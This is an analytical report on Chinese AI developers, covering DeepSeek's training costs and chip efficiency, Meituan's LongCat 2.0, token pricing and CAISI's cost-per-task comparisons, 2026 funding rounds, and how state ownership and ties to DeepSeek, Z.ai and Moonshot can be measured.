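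ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Its Seed 2.0 was nevertheless the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. If the company kept to its ban, a Chinese laboratory can reach the Chinese frontier without distilling rivals' models. But ByteDance is one of the richest developers, so its success doesn't show that a small start-up could do the same.

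Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. In October the company said that, in early results, distillers were getting 90 to 99% less data from Claude, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on that data, their progress should slow. The gap on the Intelligence Index widened soon afterwards, but new American flagship models may account for that. Chinese models released then could also have used data collected earlier, and developers may have switched to distilling other models.

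### Can developers be ranked by data efficiency?

Private, academic and state-linked laboratories have all published training token counts for at least some models, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM-130B and Intern-S1. These examples are too few to show which kind of organisation is most open about its data.

The token counts are also not comparable with one another. Intern-S1's 5 trillion tokens come on top of the data Alibaba had already used to train Qwen3, so dividing the model's capability by 5 trillion would credit the laboratory with gains from Alibaba's data. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same Chinese page can be more tokens for one model than for another. Some developers repeat their best text several times, and a total count does not separate repeated text from new text.

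Token counts alone are therefore not enough to rank the leading developers fairly by data efficiency. A fair ranking would require models of similar size and date, and records of how much distinct text each one was trained on, including the text behind any base model it was built on, and which of that text other models wrote. Researchers could rank the data sets that developers have released by training the same small model on an equal amount of text from each and testing the results on new questions, though the ranking might not hold for larger models.

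## What do training costs and prices show about efficiency?

A single dollar figure can combine the costs of chips, text and staff. The best-known figure for a Chinese model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, which is probably accurate but covers much less than most people assume.

### What the $5.6 million includes

DeepSeek added up the hours that its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final version of V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

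| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adapting the model to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Outsiders can check the hours against the model's published size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) did this with general formulas and predicted about 2.5 million hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. The close match in hours makes it unlikely that DeepSeek understated the final run by much, but this check can't detect other runs.

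DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental price, it also leaves out wages and includes the cost of hardware only for the duration of the run.

DeepSeek's published training cost covers only the final run and leaves out large expenses. At $2 per chip per hour, using its cluster of 2,048 chips for a full year would cost $36 million. The final run took about 16% of the year. If experiments filled the rest, the year's computing would cost more than six times the published figure.

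Buying the hardware costs even more. Zhao and colleagues estimate that network equipment for a cluster like DeepSeek's costs about $4,390 per chip, or $9 million for 2,048 chips. By that estimate, the network alone cost more than the reported cost of the training run. As for wages, Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so employing a hundred of them would cost $10 million to $20 million annually.

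### What R1 added

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. That September, it published a figure of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*, again at $2 per chip-hour. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 147,000 chip-hours consisted of 101,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for creating example answers.

R1's training cost excludes the roughly $6 million spent on its base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes preparatory work with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $530,000 for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, nearly twice R1's total.

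R1's figures also show that V3's are incomplete. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling it from a model in the R1 series, but counted only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training. That can't include training the R1-series model, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many chip-hours.

DeepSeek says R1 cost $294,000 to train, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The two figures are not comparable, because R1's covers one post-training stage and Altman's could cover a single pre-training run or years of work. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. That range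 is too wide to show whether DeepSeek spent less than its American rivals on a comparable project.

### How much of the chips' speed did DeepSeek use?

The published hours are more useful for measuring how well DeepSeek used its chips. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so each chip performed

(3.3 × 10^24) / (2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second

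The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so DeepSeek used about 35% of it. Zhao and colleagues give 39% because they also count the work of the attention layers, which raises the total from the simple formula's 222 billion operations per token to 250 billion.

Both percentages somewhat overstate V3's efficiency. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is about twice as high. Measured against that peak, the 39% figure falls to about 19%. Some of the time was lost because the chips waited about 2 seconds in each 19.9-second training step for work from other chips, and because up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication instead of calculation.

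The next table compares V3 with two Western open models, using the training hours in *Buy versus Build an LLM* and the same formula. All three chips have the same peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | H800 | 2.8 million | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | H200 | 6 million | 30% |
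| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | H100 | 1.4 million | 24% |

V3's share is slightly lower here because the table counts all of the model's training hours. The comparison is rough, since the hours for each model may cover different stages. Still, DeepSeek got at least as much from each chip-hour as these two developers, despite the H800's slower links. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain the whole difference.

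The table also shows that most of V3's saving relative to Apertus came from its mixture-of-experts design, and only a little from faster use of the hardware. Apertus took 2.2 times as many chip-hours to train on about the same amount of text. It needed 1.9 times as many operations, because it uses all its parameters for every token, and its chips ran about 11% slower.

### What slower or fewer chips change

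Training cost depends on the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the rent:

cost = operations / (operations per chip-hour) × rent per chip-hour

A compute factor measures efficiency only by the number of operations needed to reach a given score, not by what those operations cost. A developer with slow chips can need few operations and still pay a lot for them, while another with cheap, fast hardware can waste operations.

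Having fewer chips mainly makes training slower. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that regulations limited the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same speed per chip, 16,384 chips would have finished V3's pre-training in about a week instead of 54 days. The number of operations, chip-hours and rental cost would have been the same. So a shortage of chips can delay a developer's next model without affecting any measure of cost or compute efficiency.

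Training on slower chips takes more chip-hours. One example is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The model's download page, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Those figures imply about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, three times as many as for V3.

Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). The company did not name the supplier, but it used Huawei's software for communication between chips, as Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports. Yang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives the training speed as more than 1 trillion tokens a day. If all 50,000 chips were working, each performed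 about

6 × (48 × 10^9) × 10^12 / (50,000 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second

This speed is a fifth of what DeepSeek got from each H800. Meituan's statement that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" points to a similar speed, because two million chip-days would imply 5.8 × 10^13 operations per second per chip. Without the chip's peak speed, nobody can tell whether the hardware was slow or Meituan used it poorly. Yang reports that the team improved its use of the chips 1.5-fold and cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%, which suggests that early performance was much worse.

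For LongCat 2.0 to match V3's cost per operation, its chips would have to rent for about 39 cents an hour, compared with the $2 DeepSeek assumed for V3's. Meituan has not published LongCat's training cost. The model is good evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but not that they can do so cheaply.

According to Shen, Meituan calls the model China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. That claim is weaker than the coverage suggests, because Huawei had trained the trillion-parameter PanGu-Σ on its own Ascend chips by 2023, though on only about a hundredth as much text.

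Meituan had also built models before LongCat 2.0, although Gul writes that the company entered the race with it in June 2026. Meituan published the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) in September 2025, and *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) described another model in January. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* dates the team to 2023. The team therefore had about three years of experience, so LongCat 2.0 is poor evidence that a complete newcomer could do the same on Chinese chips.

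### Final runs and whole compute budgets

The cost of a final training run leaves out most of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, now Z.ai, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. It also found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the two companies combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Epoch AI infers from this spending that developers that copy other laboratories' methods still need to run their own experiments. That is plausible, since a published method often needs adjusting before it works in a new model. But MiniMax and Zhipu may also be experimenting to overtake their rivals, in which case the spending is weak evidence of how well copying works.

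Chinese developers trail by only about six months despite spending about a tenth as much, but shared progress accounts for part of this apparent efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer six months behind needs only about 40% as much as the leader did. That leaves a difference of about fourfold. Anthropic's spending on serving its much larger customer base could explain some of the remaining difference, as could distillation. Differences in what each company pays for the same chips make the comparison less precise.

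MiniMax and Zhipu are also small by Chinese standards. Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan (roughly $18 billion) of capital in AI in one quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Much of that equipment may serve cloud customers, but the scale of the spending means that Epoch AI's tenfold gap can't be applied to all Chinese developers.

### The money raised in 2026

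The independent model companies have raised far larger sums since then. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li (2026) in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. A month later it was seeking more money for data centres at a valuation of $71 billion, according to The News International's *DeepSeek targets new funding round to boost AI computing power* (2026).

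DeepSeek raised another $15 billion in October after increasing its target twice, according to *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026). *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) puts the round at nearly $16 billion, some of it from state-backed investors. The round's main priority was computing power, and DeepSeek is building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026).

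Huxiu reports that Z.ai is building a gigawatt-scale data centre. Z.ai began the year with about 2.3 billion yuan in cash, raised about 4 billion from its Hong Kong listing and planned to raise 15 billion in Shanghai. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion between January and late August 2026.

DeepSeek's October funding round alone was about 2,700 times the published $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run. The company is buying capacity for years of research and for serving customers, so the next model won't necessarily cost 2,700 times as much. But the gap does show that the $5.6 million figure is a poor guide to the cost of competing in 2026. Huxiu, citing widely circulated notes from an investor meeting, writes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend the money within six months.

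The companies can't yet pay for this from sales. Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had combined annualised revenue of just over $2 billion in August, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these figures come from market rumours, but even large errors would leave a wide gap. Even with investors' money, the companies can buy computing power only if they can obtain enough chips or rent them abroad.

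### Why a cheap token can make an expensive answer

Users pay for a model by the token, and commentators often cite low token prices as evidence that Chinese models are efficient. A user's bill depends on how many tokens the model needs as well as on their price:

cost = new input × price + repeated input × lower price + output × price

Repeated input is text that the developer's computers have already processed and kept in memory. Its price matters most for agents, which may send the whole record of their work to the model at every step. Output includes the model's written reasoning, so a model that produces long reasoning can be expensive to use even if its price per token is low.

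CAISI used these prices per million tokens when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026:

| | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Neither model is cheaper for every task. The next table compares a question with 20,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output, and an agent task with 1 million tokens of repeated input, 50,000 of new input and 20,000 of output. Its last two columns use V4 Pro's later list prices from the November 2026 paper *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*.

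| Hypothetical task | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro, CAISI's prices | V4 Pro, later peak price | V4 Pro, later off-peak price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3.8 cents | 5.2 cents | 4.6 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Agent task | 20.3 cents | 17.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 9.5 cents |

At CAISI's prices, V4 Pro is 39% more expensive for the question but 16% cheaper for the agent task. If it wrote twice as much output on the agent task, the task would cost 24 cents and V4 Pro would no longer be cheaper.

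Prices can also change without any change in efficiency. As the off-peak column shows, DeepSeek halves its price at quiet times, although the model does the same arithmetic at any hour. A low price can reflect spare capacity, a small profit margin or a wish to gain customers.

### CAISI's cost per solved task

CAISI avoids the problem of counting tokens by comparing what each model cost to run on tasks that both models solved. On this measure, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out two other benchmarks, one because its method could not handle partial scores and the other because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems.

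CAISI compares costs only on tasks that both models solve, so the costs are for the same work, but this leaves out money spent on failed attempts. Suppose one model costs 10 cents per attempt and solves half its tasks, while another costs 15 cents and solves 90%. The first looks cheaper by CAISI's measure, but if users pay for every attempt, each solution costs 20 cents with the first model and about 17 cents with the second. Leaving out failures probably made little difference to V4 Pro's result, because its success rate was within seven percentage points of the other model's on all seven benchmarks.

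In September 2025, CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek, finding that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. DeepSeek may have become more cost-efficient between the two evaluations, but the results can't show by how much, because the models and the number of benchmarks differ, and CAISI published an average the first time and a range the second.

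Both results also depend on a single American model. In 2026 CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Cost per task is meant to improve on cost per token, but the second rule still selects models by cost per token, so it could exclude a model with expensive tokens that needs very few of them.

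The direction of any bias is unclear. Removing expensive models makes the comparison harder for DeepSeek, since V4 Pro is then compared only with the cheapest American alternative. But Chinese models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so the first rule may have removed cheap American models that match V4 Pro on unpublished tasks. And because only one American model remained, a single price cut by OpenAI could have reversed the result without any change in either model. To support its broader claim that V4 Pro is more cost-efficient than "other models of similar capability", CAISI would need to compare it with several such models, including ones with higher token prices.

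## How can a laboratory's ties to the state be measured?

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round, but they hold about 5% of the company, and nearly all of their shares carry no votes. The tie to the state therefore looks much closer when measured by share of funding than by ownership or voting rights. Ownership is also only one part of political embeddedness.

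### What outsiders can observe

China publishes no overall measure of these ties, so researchers have to combine records that serve other purposes.

| Tie | Where to find it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct state shares | Company register; reports of listed companies | High for the Chinese company, but the register omits holding companies abroad |
| Shares held through state investment funds | The register, followed from each fund to its own investors | Moderate, because the total depends on which investors count as the state |
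| Special voting shares | Articles of association, shareholder agreements | Low for unlisted companies, which rarely publish them |
| Subsidised compute | Accounts of listed companies, local government notices | Low, because accounts often combine all grants |
| Government contracts | Public procurement notices | Moderate for civilian contracts, low for military ones and sales through resellers |
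| Party committees | Company reports, party media | Moderate on whether one exists, low on what it decides |
| Founders' public posts | Official membership lists, biographies | High for formal posts, low for informal contact |
| Legal duties | Published laws and regulations | High on the wording, low on how officials apply it |

Special voting shares are easy to miss in an ownership total. In January 2023, a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou and gained a board seat. That seat may give the state more influence than a much larger holding without one. But the subsidiary is a media business, so the stake is weak evidence about state control over Alibaba's Qwen models.

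Open-weight models make contracts harder to interpret. Chinese military hospitals and the People's Armed Police have used DeepSeek's AI in non-combat roles since March 2025. Anyone can download the models, so this use does not show that DeepSeek had a contract with the hospitals or the police.

### Why duties that bind every company do not help

China's National Intelligence Law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work. The registration rule for public AI services also covers every developer, and 302 services had registered by January 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

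These duties apply to every Chinese laboratory, so they cannot be used to tell one from another. If an index of embeddedness gave ten points to every company under the intelligence law, DeepSeek and China Telecom would both gain ten, and the gap between their scores would not change. The law matters more when a customer is choosing between a Chinese and a foreign developer.

Officials may still apply the same law differently to different companies. Useful indicators would be how long each laboratory waits for approval and how often officials ask it for data, but there is no public record of these data requests.

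Having a party committee also does little to distinguish one large company from another. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, which includes almost any large company. The committees differ in their power. At a state-owned enterprise such as China Telecom, the committee has a formal role in major decisions, which a private company's committee usually lacks.

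### State direction or mutual dependence?

Even a complete list of a laboratory's ties to the state would not show who influences whom. The ties could reflect state direction, in which the government sets the laboratory's goals and the laboratory carries them out. They could also reflect mutual dependence, in which the government needs the company's expertise and the company needs public money, approval or customers, so each can bargain with the other.

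Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, argue that the relationship is mostly collaborative. They examine the state in three roles:

- As an investor, it usually holds a minority stake. It can influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the company.
- As a regulator, the central government sets broad goals. Local governments encourage companies to follow them with subsidies, tax breaks and selective oversight, and companies help to shape the rules.
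- As a customer, it restricts what companies can do with government data. Many companies therefore rely on public, synthetic or their own data.

The last point challenges a common argument that Chinese AI companies benefit from unrestricted access to government data.

Cheng and Lim draw on corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents. Their case studies include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so the argument may fit the newer companies less well. They acknowledge that public information does not cover every channel of influence. This gap could favour their conclusion, because an official's private instruction, unlike a shareholding, may leave no record. The state could also strongly direct a company in which it holds only a minority stake, if officials can withhold an approval the company needs.

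### Who invested in DeepSeek in 2026?

DeepSeek took no outside venture capital before 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Its first outside round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, about 10 billion from Tencent and about 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. A state-backed semiconductor fund did not lead the round, despite earlier rumours that it would, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

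The only state investor reported in that round was the national AI industry investment fund, which contributed about 1 billion yuan. IT之家 reported that the fund bought its shares directly, with votes and no minimum holding period, while the other outside investors got no votes and had to keep their shares for five years.

The October round raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors' share of the money rose from 2% to 27%, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which cites figures from The Information. Most of the money went into a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. The table combines that figure with the partnership shares listed in 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

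| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Implied investment (yuan) | Implied share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 billion | 0.33% |
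| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 billion | 0.28% |

The amounts are estimates. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, so the partnership must have received about 104.5 billion. That leaves 1 billion of the round, which is what the national AI fund reportedly invested. The fund is not among the partnership's 31 new investors, so it probably bought shares directly again. Adding its 1 billion to the amounts in the table gives 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round, which matches the reported figure.

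The investors in the table together hold about 4.6% of DeepSeek. The national AI fund's shares from both rounds add roughly 0.4%, for a total of about 5%. This total counts each company's whole stake as state-owned, although some, including China Mobile and China Telecom, also have private shareholders.

*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the partnership's investors have no votes. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that Liang controls the company that manages the partnership. His economic interest in DeepSeek fell from nearly 82% to about 67%, which is still far larger than the state's.

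The negotiations also bear on the question of direction. 杨 reports that some investors tried to negotiate better terms but could not, and that at least one state investor stayed out because it would not join the partnership structure. DeepSeek could therefore do without some state money. But the national AI fund got votes in return for a small investment, and nobody outside the deal knows whether DeepSeek offered those terms freely.

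The ownership records are more reliable than the investment amounts. DeepSeek had not disclosed the size of the funding round by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

### State shares behind Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which analyses Chinese corporate records, traces 18.1% of the company's ownership to eighteen government bodies that invested through funds and partnerships.

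The method multiplies the shares along each chain of ownership. China Telecom's stake in DeepSeek is a simple example:

2.87% of the partnership × 17.265% of DeepSeek ≈ 0.50% of DeepSeek

If an investor has several chains leading to the same company, the analyst adds up the results.

This calculation measures a financial interest rather than influence, because investors in a fund usually leave voting to its manager. The largest government holder in Moonshot is the national pension fund, which has an obvious financial reason to invest. Its 7.4% stake makes up two-fifths of the 18.1%.

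The total also depends on what counts as the state. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%), government guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) separately. Adding them all would bring the total to 28%, but could count some holdings twice. WireScreen's figures for Moonshot cover only the Chinese operating company, and its holding company abroad may have quite different shareholders.

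Estimates of the state's stake in Z.ai depend heavily on how holdings are counted. WireScreen attributes 4.9% of the company to government bodies and another 3.5% to Tsinghua University, but local government funds held about 16% just before the listing. The 16% figure counts the funds' entire stakes, which probably explains most of the difference.

Local state funds from Beijing and Tianjin had already backed Z.ai. In March 2025, Hangzhou City Investment Group's industrial fund, Zhuhai's state-owned Huafa Group and a state investor from Chengdu also invested.

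### Why did the US put Zhipu on its Entity List?

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and several subsidiaries to its Entity List. The department said they had helped China modernise its military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. American companies now need a licence to export controlled technology to them.

The US notice listing Zhipu did not identify a weapon, contract or military customer. US rules require only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American interests, based on specific facts that officials need not publish. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. The claim that Zhipu supported the military therefore remains an allegation.

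Z.ai's documented government work is civilian. In May 2025 it won a contract worth 61.28 million yuan (about US$8.5 million) for city projects in Hangzhou. Huxiu reports that domestic government and business customers, and installations on customers' own computers, still provide an important share of its revenue. That share includes revenue from private businesses, so it does not show how much Z.ai earns from the state.

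A US restriction is also a poor indicator to add to an index of state ties. If American officials listed a company partly because of its state investors, the index would count the same ties twice.

### Mapping people

WireScreen also maps people. It started with a list of 52 leaders in Chinese AI that the magazine The Wire China published in February 2025, then added three investors whose firms had backed several of the leading start-ups. Its statistics exclude these three investors.

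Seven of the 52 are Communist Party members, and 12 work for organisations on US restriction lists. Only one person is in both groups. By comparison, 16 have worked at Microsoft.

These numbers describe a list that editors chose, not a random sample of the industry. The list includes four government policymakers and five people from state laboratories, which makes political ties more likely. If all four policymakers are party members, at most three of the other 48 are. Party membership is also weak evidence of influence, because the party has about 100 million members.

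The list also goes out of date quickly. The count of 12 leaves out people at BAAI, which was added to the Entity List in March 2025, and at Alibaba and Baidu, which the US Defense Department added to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026. Alibaba had said that an earlier US accusation that it helped the Chinese military was completely false.

A map of careers can show who had the chance to influence whom, but not whether they did. It would be more useful for comparing laboratories if it covered the same positions at each one, such as the founder, chief executive and chief scientist.

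### The evidence for six laboratories

The table separates documented ties from allegations and unanswered questions. The dates show when each tie began or when the records were current.

| Laboratory | Documented ties | Alleged or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI fund has voting shares (June 2026); state investors hold about 5% (November 2026) | Unclear: whether the fund's second investment carries votes; any compute subsidies |
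| Z.ai | Local government funds held about 16% (before January 2026 listing); Hangzhou contract (May 2025) | Alleged: support for military modernisation (January 2025). Unclear: share of revenue from government |
| Moonshot | Government bodies indirectly hold 18.1% of the Beijing company (August 2026) | Unclear: when they invested; state ownership of the company abroad |
| Alibaba | State fund bought 1% of a media subsidiary (January 2023) | Alleged: US designation as a military company (June 2026). Unclear: state influence over Qwen |
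| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-linked institute (since 2020); led a national standards group on large models (July 2023) | Unclear: exact legal structure and sources of funding |
| China Telecom | Central government control (throughout 2020–2026) | Unclear: how far officials direct its model research |

The four private laboratories have no natural ranking by their ties to the state. Moonshot has the highest traced state ownership, DeepSeek has a state shareholder with reported voting rights, and Z.ai has a documented government contract. Any single score would depend on how much weight the researcher gave to ownership, voting rights and government contracts.

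Recorded Future calls Shanghai AI Laboratory "almost certainly state-affiliated" but says that its exact structure is unclear. The laboratory is a "new-type" research institution, and not all such institutions receive government funding.

### Which ties came before success?

Investors and officials seek out successful companies, so a laboratory's tie to the state may be a result of its leading model rather than a cause. A rough way to tell is to check whether the tie began before or after the laboratory first led a major ranking of Chinese models.

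DeepSeek first led in December 2024 with V3, before any of the state investments described here. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Neither that meeting nor the money raised in 2026 can explain how the company built V3.

Alibaba first led a major ranking in September 2023, after the state fund bought into its media subsidiary but before the US designation. It is unclear whether government bodies invested in Moonshot before or after it first led, in November 2025, because WireScreen's ownership figures are from August 2026 and do not show when each body invested. Older versions of the company register could help date the investments. Shanghai AI Laboratory and China Telecom had state ties from the start, but neither has led a major ranking.

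Most of Z.ai's documented ties to the state predate June 2026, when it first topped the rankings. But the rankings begin only in September 2023, and GLM-130B was already one of China's strongest models in 2022. If GLM-130B counts as the company's first leading model, most of the state investment came after the company's success.

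## Do laboratories closer to the state perform better or worse?

No state-linked laboratory has led a major ranking of Chinese language models since September 2023. This could mean that closeness to the state makes a laboratory worse. But the same pattern would appear if the state mostly paid for other kinds of work, or if the strongest companies avoided its money. There are three main hypotheses about how ties and performance are related:

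- Ties help. Government customers can supply data that nobody else has, state funds can supply capital, and local governments can subsidise computing power.
- Ties hurt. Officials can set targets that distract from research or press a laboratory to use slower Chinese chips, and foreign governments can cut it off from their technology.
- Success attracts ties. State investors and officials seek out laboratories that already have strong models.

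The hypotheses differ most clearly in their predictions about timing.

| Hypothesis | Before the tie | After the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ties help | No particular pattern | The laboratory gains on similar ones |
| Ties hurt | No particular pattern | The laboratory falls behind similar ones |
| Success attracts ties | The laboratory is already unusually strong | The tie itself changes nothing |

More than one hypothesis can be true of the same laboratory. For example, a strong model might attract attention from officials, which then slows work on the next model.

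### Government contracts and facial recognition

The best evidence that ties to the state can help comes from companies that make facial-recognition software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines what happened after these companies won contracts from police forces and other public security agencies. A company that analyses street-camera video for the police can train its software on that video, then use the trained software in products for shops. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

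Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. They measured innovation by counting the software products each company registered with the government.

Companies that win police contracts may be better than those that don't, so the study compared winners with one another. It classed a contract as data-rich if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. In simplified form, the equation is:

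total software = company effect + period effect + change after any contract + extra change after a data-rich contract + remainder

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the period effect removes trends they all share. The table gives the results for commercial products.

| Time since first contract | Change after a data-scarce contract | Extra change after a data-rich contract |
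|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +2.2 products | +1.0 |
| 2 years | +4.0 products | +0.8 |
| 3 years | +5.8 products | +1.9 |

The extra 1.9 products after three years equal 20% of what the companies had produced before their contracts. The 95% range is about 0.8 to 2.9. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products than the others, so the extra commercial work did not come at the expense of their government work. The figures for data-scarce contracts are weaker evidence, because a company may win its first contract when it is growing anyway.

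Companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital than the others, but both groups had been releasing software at similar rates before their contracts. Controlling for age, capital and earlier output barely changed the result. This is fairly convincing evidence of a causal effect.

However, the effect comes from data rather than political connections. Both groups had a police customer. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or those from a company's home province, where its connections should be strongest.

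The data effect probably carries over only weakly to language models, because street-camera video is of little use to them. Government records on health or law could be more useful, but Cheng and Lim found that the state restricts how companies can use them. Some of the benefit could still carry over, because companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, a skill any large training run requires.

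Government customers may also matter less to a laboratory that gives its models away. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, report that state-owned enterprises and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek may have earned nothing from much of this use.

### Government investment funds

Any kind of AI company can use government money more easily than police data. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied 1,863 government venture capital funds with total capital of US$912 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the money these funds invested went through other funds, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of ownership. They found that US$184 billion had reached 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

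Government funds chose companies that had produced about a third as much AI software at the time of investment as those chosen by private funds. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by about 500%, growing faster than the privately backed companies, which still had more software in total.

Part of this difference in growth may come from the lower starting point. For example, a company that goes from 2 products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from 6 to 24 grows by 300%, even though it adds 18 products rather than 10.

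The order of investment is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that success attracts state ties. Of the 9,623 companies, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and the government money came first in about 71% of these cases. Private investors were more likely to follow if a government fund had chosen the company directly rather than through another fund, especially if the company had little software to show. They may have taken the government's choice as a sign that the company would do well under future policy.

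Beraja and colleagues present these results as descriptive and say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost. Government funds may have picked companies that would have grown quickly anyway.

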